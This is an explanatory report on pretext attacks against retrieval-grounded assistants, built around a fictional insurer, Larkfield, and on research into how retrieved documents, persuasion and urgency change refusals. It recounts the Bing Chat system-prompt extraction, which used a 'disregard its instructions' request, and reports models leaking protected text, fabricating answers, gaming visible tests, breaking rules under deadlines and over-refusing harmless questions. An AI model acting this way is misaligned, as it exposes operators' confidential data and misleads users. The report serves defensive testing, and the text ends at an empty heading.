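# Pretext attacks on retrieval-grounded assistants and how refusals are tested

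## What a retrieval-grounded assistant should decline, and what a pretext is

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model that receives a user's question along with passages from a document collection and is instructed to answer from those passages. Companies use such assistants for customer support, searching internal files and answering questions from the web. The operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant, wants it to decline when the answer would reveal something the user has no right to see, which is called refusal. The operator also wants it to decline legitimate requests that the documents don't answer, which is called abstention.

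A pretext is a story or framing, such as a flood in the kitchen, a manager's approval, or a part in a play, that makes a request seem proper to grant. It may lead an assistant to disclose information it should withhold or to make up an answer that is not in the documents.

### From question to reply

Larkfield is a fictional home insurer with a support assistant on its website. Four bodies of text feed the assistant:

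- Public policy documents: policy wordings and guides to making a claim.
- Internal staff procedures, for instance the amount below which a claims handler may pay without sending an inspector. The assistant needs these to tell customers which form to fill in and what happens next.
- Customer records: addresses, policies, payments, past claims.
- A system prompt, which is the operator's instructions. It stands before every conversation, and customers normally never see it. Larkfield's has rules to answer only from the passages, to admit it when they contain no answer, to discuss a customer's record only with that customer, and to keep both the staff procedures and the system prompt confidential.

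Suppose a signed-in customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe. Software around the model turns her message into a search query, and a search engine returns the best-matching passages. These might include the policy's clause on escaping water and a page of the claims guide. They might also include a paragraph on when a handler may skip the inspection, because the staff procedures are in the same index. The software then combines the system prompt, the passages, the earlier conversation and the new question into a single input, from which the model writes its reply.

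Real products work similarly. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the company's web-search assistant, lists the user's prompt, recent conversation history, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's word for the system prompt, as inputs to the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds tool outputs, which at Larkfield would include a lookup in the customer database.

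The search step causes some of the trouble. It returns the closest matches even when no passage answers the question, so the model often receives text that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. Unless someone has built permissions into the search, it also ranks by relevance alone, so a staff-only paragraph can be the top result.

### What the right reply is

The answer to the burst pipe question is plain in the policy wording, and the assistant should give it. It should also tell the customer her own excess (the part of a claim she pays herself) and, if the guide covers it, how long a claim usually takes. Declining any of these would be over-refusal, which is also a failure and is expensive for a support desk.

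The assistant should refuse to state the no-inspection threshold, even when the figure is in its input. It should also refuse to discuss a neighbour's claims or recite its system prompt. It should abstain if the customer asks about a pipe in her garden studio and the policy wording never mentions outbuildings, or if she asks about next year's premium. When it abstains, it should tell her that the documents don't answer her question and refer her to a person who can.

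When an assistant fails to refuse, it discloses something protected, such as Larkfield's threshold, which it can do only if the figure has reached its input. When it fails to abstain, it usually makes up an answer because the passages don't contain one. A tester therefore compares a suspected disclosure with the protected text, and a suspected fabrication with the passages. Disclosure doesn't have to be word for word. Nayan and colleagues count near-verbatim text, text with the same meaning, and content that an attacker pieces together from several replies. A customer who learns that claims of a certain size never get a visit has learned a good deal about the threshold, even if the assistant never gave a number.

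Assistants also fabricate answers when no one is attacking them. Microsoft conceded that its assistant sometimes produced "ungrounded" statements, meaning statements that its input sources did not support. Early evaluations suggested that these were more common for calculations, financial information, exact dates and specific prices, which are the kinds of things people ask an insurer about. So a made-up answer under a pretext is little evidence of the pretext's effect unless we know how often the assistant makes things up when asked plainly.

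Microsoft's definition includes recent conversation among the sources that can support a statement. On that reading, an assistant that repeats a customer's mistaken belief about her cover has given a grounded answer. Larkfield would do better with a stricter rule that counts only the documents and the customer's record as support.

### Why a rule in the system prompt enforces nothing

All of this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct their prompts, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) summarise a ranking that several vendors have published, in which the operator's prompt has high authority, the user's message medium, and retrieved documents none. They add that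 the ranking is not a standard and that vendors differ on parts of it. The ranking describes how a model should behave, and no mechanism beyond training enforces it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can pass user input to a database so that the engine will never execute it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Larkfield's confidentiality rule makes a refusal more likely, but other text in the same input can make it less likely again. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has privileges that the user lacks, and the user can get it to use them. The post advises assuming that this weakness will remain and putting the real limits outside the model,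 in ordinary code that behaves the same way every time.

That advice works well for customer records. If the search and the database lookup run with the signed-in customer's permissions, the neighbour's claims never enter the input, so no pretext can extract them. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) widely used list of security risks, gives similar advice about the system prompt. The prompt should not contain passwords or control access, and training a model to keep it private doesn't guarantee that it will. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application, even without seeing the wording. The 2026 edition of the list applies this to other "hidden context", such as tool descriptions and policy information. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*,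 developers should assume that users could discover all of it.

On this view, a leaked system prompt matters little if the operator kept secrets out of it. That seems right for system prompts, but the staff procedures still need protection. Larkfield's assistant needs those passages to do its job, so a permission filter can't just remove them. Once the threshold is in the input, only the model's refusal and any check Larkfield runs on the outgoing reply can keep it from the customer.

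### Pretext and target

The target is what the person making a request wants: the threshold, the neighbour's claims, the system prompt, or a definite answer about the garden studio. Someone who wants the threshold might try different pretexts, such as pleading that water is coming through the ceiling, claiming to work in the claims department, or asking for a short scene in which a handler trains a new colleague. The same pretext can also serve different targets, since the leaking ceiling could accompany a request for any of the four.

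The system prompt is a target, and an attacker can use any pretext to try to extract it. People often list "system prompt extraction" alongside role-play and urgency, which are pretexts.

Researchers draw the same distinction under various names. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. The assigned tasks included extracting pieces of the system prompt, getting the model to reveal a hidden word and triggering hallucinations. They then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique, using a separate scheme of seven families. The same technique labels applied to both disclosure and fabrication tasks.

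*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of framing. The researchers gave each model two harmless instructions that contradict each other, for example to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces it. With nothing added, models tried to do both in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, such as a plea of crisis or a claim of rank, and counted how often the model followed that instruction alone. For comparison, they put nonsense of similar length in the same place. The meaningful phrases averaged eight words and raised the count by 43% to 233% over the nonsense across Kimi-K2, two Qwen3 models and two Mistral models. The results show that framing can change a model's behaviour even when the task stays the same, but they don't measure how often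 framing gets past an operator's rule, because the prompts contained no secret and no system prompt.

Damianakis and Psounis provide the most useful scheme for sorting pretexts. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They identify six things: the instruction, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the response. The pretexts below come from the last three.

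| Pretext | What the user adds to the request | Class in Damianakis and Psounis | Group in Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Harm will follow unless the answer comes now | Social engineering | Emotional |
| Authority | A manager, regulator or expert has approved it | Social engineering | Hierarchical |
| Claimed identity | The user is a member of staff, a developer or an auditor | Social engineering | Hierarchical |
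| Role-play | The assistant is to speak as a character | Scenario framing | Narrative |
| Hypothetical | The question concerns an imagined case or world | Scenario framing | Narrative |
| Format request | The reply must take a set form that leaves no room to decline | Output coercion | Left out |

Claimed identity and role-play are easy to mix up, and Damianakis and Psounis have a rule for it. A human who claims a role is giving a reason to comply. A role handed to the model changes the situation in which it judges the request. Similarly, a purpose in the real world counts as a reason, while a fictional world counts as a situation. (They reserve the word "pretext" for one technique within social engineering. The broader sense used here takes in the whole table.)

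Unlike the other pretexts, format requests involve hardly any story. They still count as pretexts because they make the request look like clerical work. A customer who insists on just a yes or no about the garden studio rules out the only correct reply, which is that the policy wording doesn't cover the point. She may have no ulterior motive for asking this way.

The other three items on the list of six (overriding instructions, imitating system messages, and disguising text through encoding or rewording) need no cover story, though attackers often add one. Attacks commonly combine techniques. In 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis found that the median template used two of their six classes and three separate techniques, and only 38.3% used a single class. If a customer claims to be a handler, pleads an emergency and demands a one-word answer, and the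 assistant gives in, testers can't tell which of the three caused the failure. A test suite therefore has to vary pretext and target separately, as the rows and columns of a grid.

### The attacker

Jailbreaking, prompt injection and extraction overlap. Jailbreaking gets a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection uses text to override the instructions that an application or its user has given the model. Extraction gets hidden text, such as the system prompt, out of the model.

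A customer who talks Larkfield's assistant into revealing the threshold has carried out an injection, not a jailbreak, because no developer trains a model to treat inspection thresholds as dangerous and the rule exists only in Larkfield's system prompt. This is a reason not to rely much on a model's record against jailbreaks when judging it as a support assistant. Nayan and colleagues make the general point that success on one of these objectives doesn't establish success on another.

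The attacker considered here is a user typing into the chat. She knows roughly what kind of application she is using and sees its replies. She cannot access the model's weights or system prompt, browse the document collection, or plant anything in it. She can ask as often as she likes, mix in innocent questions, and reword a request after each refusal.

That leaves out indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the assistant later retrieves. In EchoLeak, a 2025 example, an attacker used an email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, though the victim had typed nothing suspicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported in August 2026 that practitioners had ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents remained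 relatively few.

"Attacker" is also a harsh word for some of these people. The ceiling may really be leaking, and the person who says she works in claims may really work there. The model can't check, but Larkfield can verify staff through the staff login, so an honest claims handler who types into the customer chat should get the same refusal as anyone else.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft announced its new Bing, with a chat assistant built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the assistant to print its system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), Liu asked it to disregard its instructions and write out the text that came before the conversation. Ars Technica attributes his success to the model processing the whole exchange as a single document. The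 instructions gave the assistant the codename Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. In an excerpt that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) posted on 9 February, one rule has Sydney decline if a user asks for its rules, because they are "confidential and permanent".

At that point nobody outside the two companies could be sure that the text was real, because a model that produces false answers can also produce a fake system prompt. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list using a different pretext, posing as a developer at OpenAI. The match between the replies the two students received was good evidence that the list was genuine, and Microsoft confirmed that it was on 14 February.

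By 10 February Liu's original request had stopped working. Liu tried a different method and got the system prompt again.

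## How retrieved documents change what a model refuses

Language models learn to refuse mainly from requests with no documents attached. In a retrieval-grounded assistant, nearly every request comes with passages and an instruction to answer from them. Training makes refusals likely for certain inputs, and the passages change the input. The model may then grant a request that it would have refused without them, even though the user's wording is the same.

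Most research on how retrieved documents affect refusals uses dangerous requests, such as how to make a weapon, which developers train models to refuse. The rates below measure how reliably models still refuse when retrieved passages are added to the request. They don't estimate how often Larkfield's assistant would leak the insurer's no-inspection threshold, because models have no comparable training to withhold it.

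### Safe models with safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered from its own knowledge, then from the five best-matching paragraphs of English Wikipedia, then from those paragraphs and its own knowledge together. A classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. (The researchers counted unsafe replies, not refusals. The two don't quite mirror each other, because a model can give a harmless reply without refusing.)

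When given retrieved passages, eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe replies. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its failures spread from seven of the sixteen risk categories to all sixteen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed.

Of the document sets retrieved from Wikipedia, 94.7% contained no harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of questions when the passages were safe and 31.5% when they weren't. Because safe sets were much more common, they accompanied 81.8% of its unsafe replies. In a sample of these replies, An and colleagues found that models put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added material from their training, although they were told to use only the documents. A single document, nearly always a safe one, was enough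 to change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception because it gave slightly fewer unsafe replies when it had passages. The researchers then gave every model 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Gemma-7B declined 22.2% of them, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. It often failed to find the answer and said there wasn't one. This would look like caution in a test with only harmful questions, so a refusal test also needs questions that the assistant should answer.

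Two other studies found the same general effect. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested models on a set of harmful web tasks. Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of them without retrieval and 65% when it could search Wikipedia, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B's refusal rate fell from 91% to 70%. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that plain retrieval raised Qwen-2.5-7B's harmful replies from 14.3% to 51.0% on one set of questions, but Qwen-2.5-14B's only from 8.8% to 17.3%. The size of the effect varies too much between models for an operator to apply one model's figure to another.

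### Controlling what the passages contain

An and colleagues let a search engine choose the passages, so they couldn't control how much each one gave away. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search engine and supplied the passages themselves. They posed each harmful question under four conditions:

- No retrieval: the model receives only the question.
- Random: the passages are harmless and about something else, such as gardening.
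- On-topic: the passages concern the same subject but don't contain the answer.
- Exact-answer: the passage contains at least part of the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 987 questions from Wikipedia articles, covering 20 kinds of harm, and the experiments used a more evenly spread subset of 346. A separate model found that the exact-answer passages fully answered 58% of the questions and partly answered the rest, while the on-topic passages answered none. Five open models produced 6,920 replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each conveyed the specific harmful content of a reference answer. Human annotators agreed with its judgments at least 95% of the time on a sample of 100.

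The table gives the share of replies that conveyed the harmful answer.

| Model | No retrieval | Random | On-topic | Exact-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was harmful. They flagged fewer replies than one would expect from the table, partly because they can judge an accurate account of a historical crime to be harmless. As in the table, every model did worst when given the exact answer and best when given random passages. Compared with no retrieval, on-topic passages did not raise the rate of harmful replies for Gemma, Llama or Ministral, but they raised Phi's slightly and Qwen's clearly.

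These results confirm that a model that is safe without documents may not be safe with them. Phi and Llama were the safest models with and without passages, which fits An and colleagues' view that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. But Qwen was third safest without passages and the least safe with on-topic or exact-answer passages. Qwen's responses also matched the 2025 finding that a passage without the answer can lead a model to answer from its own knowledge. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it had on-topic passages, it noted that they lacked the details but still listed steps.

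Safe documents do not generally have this effect, since three of the five models in the benchmark showed no such rise. The two studies probably disagree in part because they define a safe passage differently. An and colleagues counted a passage as safe unless two classifiers both flagged it, so some "safe" passages may have supplied part of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded any on-topic set that supplied part of an answer.

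They also expected models that read documents well to be more dangerous, as the Gemma-7B episode suggests. Instead, when the answer was supplied, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (correlation −0.70), though five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. All five answered more than 80% of the harmless questions when the answer was in the passages, so none of them looks safe merely because it can't do the task.

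The benchmark also helps explain why irrelevant passages seem so protective. Without documents, Phi declined a question about a method for causing fatal car crashes, calling the subject inappropriate. With gardening passages, it declined because the documents didn't mention the subject. In this report's terms, the second reply is an abstention, and Phi may well answer if given a passage that contains the answer. Such abstentions became more common as the passages became less relevant, and they partly explain the low figures in the random column.

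For Larkfield, the exact-answer column is the closest match, because the threshold is written in a staff procedure that the search engine can return. If a test question doesn't retrieve that procedure, the assistant will pass without having had anything to disclose. The percentages shouldn't be applied to Larkfield, because all five models are small and each was run only once. The researchers also left out commercial models because the questions would have breached the providers' terms.

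### Longer input, instructions or content

One explanation is that any long input weakens refusals, because safety training mostly used short inputs. The random passages made every model safer, which counts against this. The comparison isn't perfectly matched for length, though. In the example record that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the random passages total about 8,000 characters and the on-topic ones about 34,000. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence against the length explanation: they found that one retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals, and that retrieving ten at a time over several searches added little.

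Length may affect refusals when inputs are much longer. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. Refusals rose from about 5% to 40% in GPT-4.1-nano, fell by at least half from about 80% in Grok 4 Fast, and stayed high in GPT-5. A support assistant with five paragraphs in its input has far less text than that, and an effect that changes direction between models can't explain a fairly consistent fall in refusals.

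Yu and colleagues suspect that the instructions are responsible, because an agent prompted to search, fetch and summarise may treat a harmful request as another summary to write. When they added safety reminders to the prompts of one web-browsing set-up, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose from 61% to 82%, the same as without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 63% to 68%, compared with 75% without retrieval. So the wording of the prompt matters, at least for some models. An and colleagues found almost no difference between "use only the documents" and "use the documents and your own knowledge", but the model was instructed to use the passages in both cases.

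*RAG-Safety-Bench* doesn't settle this either. Its no-retrieval prompt tells the model to use only its own knowledge, while its other prompts tell it to use only the documents. Comparing random with on-topic passages is fair because the instruction stays the same, but any comparison with no retrieval changes both the instruction and the presence of documents. None of these studies tested adding the same passages without telling the model to answer from them.

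Harmful content in the passages has the clearest effect, as the exact-answer column shows, but other factors matter too. When Zhan and colleagues removed harmful documents for a Qwen-2.5-7B search agent that they had trained to answer questions well, its harmful replies fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%.

Subject matter seems to account for some of the remainder. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measured the probability that a model's reply would open with a refusal. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 0.834 without a web page, 0.181 with a page on the topic of the request, and 0.770 with an off-topic page fetched in the same way. Masking the on-topic page's subject terms raised it to 0.654. These figures overstate the usual size of the effect because they come from 50 requests chosen for having already shown it. They are better evidence that the effect depends on the page's relevance rather than on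 the mere act of fetching a page. The evidence comes largely from Qwen-2.5 models, although the paper also reports the effect in closed models.

### When harmful passages cause over-refusal

Harmful passages can also make a model decline a harmless question. Suppose an honest customer asks Larkfield which photographs to send with a claim, and the search returns a staff page on how people fake water damage. The model may refuse because its input now contains a description of fraud.

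In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) built the RAGRefuse benchmark to measure how retrieved passages affect refusals. It combines harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, in fifteen arrangements of harmless and harmful text. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the 495-item test set, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals stayed low when every passage was harmless and roughly doubled when a harmful passage sat between two harmless ones. They rose further as the number of harmful passages grew, and were most common for chemistry.

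The 53.4% is probably too high as a measure of over-refusal. The prompt restricted the model to the passages, and the judge counted as refusals some replies that said the question couldn't be answered and suggested something else. If all the passages are harmful and none answers the question, that reply is a correct abstention. This objection applies less to the mixed sets, because they include harmless text retrieved for the question.

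Maskey and colleagues also shifted the model's internal activations towards those it had when answering normally, which cut the Llama figure to 4.3%. They tuned this adjustment on part of the test set and did not report how often the adjusted model refused harmful questions. An operator would want that figure before using the method, since the adjustment could also make the model refuse fewer harmful questions.

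### Why the whole assistant needs testing

Parts of the application other than the model can also change the outcome. Larkfield's assistant, for example, can look up customer records. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal behaviour appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test of five models on 2,304 prompts, models sometimes refused in text but still carried out the unsafe tool call. This gap reached 66% of the requests refused in chat. A tester at Larkfield who reads only the replies could miss a lookup of the neighbour's record.

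Retrieved documents can also change the verdicts of safety filters. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless retrieved passages to the inputs of five filter models. The filters reversed 10.9% of their verdicts on questions and 8.4% on replies, and most of the reversals replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. A single document produced most of the effect.

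*LongGuard* (2026) found that filters' detection of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25% as harmless material expanded the input from 250 to 32,000 words. Detection fell much less when the unsafe text was repeated to fill the same space, so dilution caused most of the drop. Larkfield could keep the retrieved passages out of its filter's input, but a filter meant to catch leaked staff procedures needs some information about what those procedures contain.

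An attacker's wording also changes which documents the search returns. An and colleagues used automated methods to find text that, added to a harmful question, made Llama-3-8B comply. Most of these attacks failed once the model also received passages, so testing a model without retrieval can overstate a risk as well as understate it. Attacks developed with a fixed set of passages worked better, but their success dropped again when the search engine ran on the altered question and returned different documents.

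An ordinary pretext could have a similar effect. A customer's story about a flooded kitchen becomes part of the search query, and it may bring up a staff page on emergency payments that a plain question would not. Testers should therefore save the retrieved passages with every reply. Otherwise they can't tell whether the story weakened the model's refusal or caused the search to retrieve the protected text.

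## Urgency, authority and false claims of identity

A pretext can also influence the model directly, without changing the search results. Suppose the staff procedure containing Larkfield's no-inspection threshold is already in the input, and a customer asks for the threshold. The assistant should refuse, so the customer adds a pretext to persuade it to answer.

An urgent story gives the assistant a reason to skip a check. She writes that water is coming through the ceiling and her builder needs an answer now. Urgency should sometimes change the reply, and here a good assistant would tell her to turn off the water and give her the number of the emergency line, but an emergency doesn't change who may see the threshold.

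Claiming authority gives the assistant a reason to defer. If an attacker says a claims manager has already approved the disclosure, the decision no longer seems to be the assistant's to make.

A user who claims an identity is telling the assistant that its rules permit her request, rather than asking it to break them. For example, claims handlers are allowed to see the threshold, so a user might say she is a handler, and the assistant can't tell from the chat whether she is. Forged consent works similarly. The user says that her neighbour has agreed to share his claims history, and the assistant can't ask him.

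### Persuasion on borderline requests

For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Each conversation included a request for one of six pieces of restricted technical information. The researchers had tested many candidates beforehand and picked the six from those that models sometimes refused and sometimes granted.

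The researchers tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, request, principle and prompt version 500 times. Because newer models often hedge, a language model graded each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that withheld key details, or a full answer. Its grades correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73.

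Persuasion raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that identified the tactic, such as "The user is trying to butter me up". The table describes each principle using the researchers' published example.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | With persuasion |
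|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already granted an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking was a sister, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people were said to do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking was a famous expert, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A countdown showed that the service was about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
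| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user had gone to more trouble to share material | 24% | 31% |

These results do not support a ranking of the principles. Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle, and the control results support this. Models complied with 54% of the scarcity controls but only 25% of the authority controls, although both used the same six underlying requests and neither contained any persuasion. In the published examples, the scarcity prompts look like data sent to software, while the authority prompts describe a scene with characters. The 29-point gap is about three times the effect of the countdown. A countdown in another setting might easily have scored higher or lower.

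Commitment has the largest increase, at 36 points, but its comparison is also the least clean. The published control contains only the final request, while the persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model answered something similar. Part of the increase may come from having that earlier answer in the input, since it could serve as a template for the next one.

The authority test also differs from what Larkfield would face. The expert is a character in an imagined scene, so the prompt combines authority with role-play. The comparison is still fair because both versions include the scene, but it doesn't test what happens when a user says her claims manager has approved a disclosure.

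The effects were much larger in the team's pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Half of the pilot tested whether the model would insult the user when asked. For that request, naming a famous AI developer instead of an unknown person raised compliance from 32% to 72%, and a 60-second time limit raised it from 13% to 85%. The gain from a countdown fell from 72 points in the pilot to 9 points in the main study. Newer models may well be less susceptible to time pressure, but the team also changed the wording of the countdown and replaced the request for an insult with one for restricted information, which is a much more serious thing to ask for. The pilot's figures are best treated as historical results, not as estimates for current models.

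### Pressure on answers that a model can check

Pressure tactics seem to matter far less in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer, or endorse a user's view, when the user pushes. The researchers tested eight models on 200 questions with reasoning off, and retested two of them at maximum reasoning. The user asked each question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer for three more turns. When a question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

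The push came in 13 versions. One only repeated the answer, more directly each time. Eight put a fallacious argument before the same words, including one appeal to authority, and four put an emotional appeal before them. Two language models graded 103,939 replies.

Among the eight models with reasoning off, the model adopted the pushed answer by the last turn in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 13.2% with emotional framing and 12.9% with fallacious arguments. Both kinds of framing were also slightly less effective than repetition when Yang and colleagues compared the same models on the same questions.

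The kind of question made a much bigger difference. Models adopted the pushed answer in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts, 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of those about personal choices. To compare the factors, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted when a language model would give in, then removed one factor at a time. The full model scored 0.523 on McFadden's R², which measures how much better a model predicts than one that always assumes the average rate. Removing the kind of question cost 0.485, removing the model family cost 0.139, and removing the pressure tactic cost 0.009. (The losses add up to more than the total because the factors interact.)

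Yang and colleagues explain much of this by how hard the user's claim is to check. They wrote pairs of puzzle questions that shared the same clues. Models adopted the user's wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it, and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On hard puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve it. So most of these failures came from models that had no reliable answer and followed a user who sounded sure. At maximum reasoning, the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, adopted no wrong answers on the puzzles and equations.

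### How both results can hold

Persuasion can increase compliance most on borderline requests. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, it roughly doubled the odds of compliance, from 0.55 to 1.05. As an illustration, if a pretext doubled the odds for every request, a request that a model grants 35% of the time would succeed about 52% of the time, but one that it grants 1% of the time would succeed only about 2% of the time. Meincke and colleagues chose requests where persuasion could have a visible effect, while Yang and colleagues included many simple facts, which models hardly ever gave up, whatever the user said.

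The choice of questions also affects how much the kind of question can explain. When results range from 1.3% to 77.0%, the kind of question can explain a great deal. Meincke and colleagues removed most of that variation by asking for the same kind of thing every time. Therefore, neither 16 points nor 0.009 is a general measure of how strong persuasion is.

The two studies also use different baselines. In the PNAS study, most controls were plain requests without the persuasive element. In the sycophancy study, even the mildest condition had a user who insisted on an answer three times, and 84.0% of the final adoptions first appeared right after the first push. The arguments and emotional appeals came on top of that pressure and added nothing to it. The different baselines don't explain why they did slightly worse than repetition. Perhaps an obviously bad argument makes a claim look less credible.

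A model can check a claim about a puzzle against the clues, but a request for restricted information contains no false statement to find. Whether the model grants the request depends on how it applies a rule.

Larkfield's assistant gets both kinds of message. If a customer insists that her excess is lower than it is, and her record is in the input, the assistant can check the record, so her tone should matter little. If she asks for the no-inspection threshold, her request is more like those in the PNAS study, because the assistant has only a rule to go on. Even so, the 16-point rise may not apply to Larkfield, because neither study tested an operator's own rule, and Yang and colleagues used no system prompt.

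### Urgency on its own

The mildest effect of urgency is that answers get shorter. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six open models 2,017 questions on everyday science, mathematics and graduate-level science, with and without a sentence saying that the user was in a hurry. The sentence shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on the everyday questions, 8.4% on the mathematics and 5.5% on the graduate-level questions. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets, and five of the six models scored slightly higher on the graduate-level set when the sentence was included.

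That is reassuring about correctness, but every question had a right answer and no rule against giving it. The scores also wouldn't show whether a shorter answer had left out a caveat. At an insurer, the caveat may be the important part, for instance when a policy covers a burst pipe only if the customer reports it within 30 days.

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, tested whether emotional follow-up messages lead a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, to take shortcuts. The model had to write code under constraints that made a correct solution impossible, so the honest reply was to say so. After an urgent message, 3 of 20 replies contained words that suggested a shortcut, such as writing code to suit the visible tests. None of 20 did after a calm message, and 11 of 20 did after a message that openly accepted a shortcut, so permission seems to have mattered more than urgency.

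Even the small effect of urgency is doubtful. The urgent message also asked for something that worked on the visible inputs, and the calm one repeated that the task was impossible. Usman counted shortcuts by searching for particular words, and didn't have people check the results.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve models responded to urgency and other kinds of pressure when acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt described an environmental regulation on large purchases, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. An employee then applied nine kinds of pressure, including a deadline, a claim that a manager had approved an exception, and a blunt statement that the employee was overruling the regulation.

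Of the pressures tested, a deadline reduced compliance the most. In one setting, the prompt stated the regulation as a fact, not a command, and mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed. With a deadline added, every model chose a certified supplier 9% of the time or less. Several models rarely chose one in that setting even without pressure, including Grok 4.1 Fast (8%) and Gemini 3 Flash (10%). But GPT-OSS-120B fell from at least 84% to 9% under the deadline, compared with 67% under the blunt override.

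The deadline added pressure, but it also gave the employee a practical reason to use an uncertified supplier. Certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver and the others took two or three, and the system prompt included an instruction to care about delivery times. To isolate urgency, Okamoto and colleagues would have had to give all the suppliers the same delivery time.

When models faced a deadline, adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. This suggests that urgency is hardest to resist when the rule really conflicts with what the user needs. A customer with a flooded kitchen who wants to know whether she can start repairs before an inspector comes faces such a conflict. Based on the available evidence, I would expect much less effect if a customer only said she was in a hurry.

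### Authority and invented evidence

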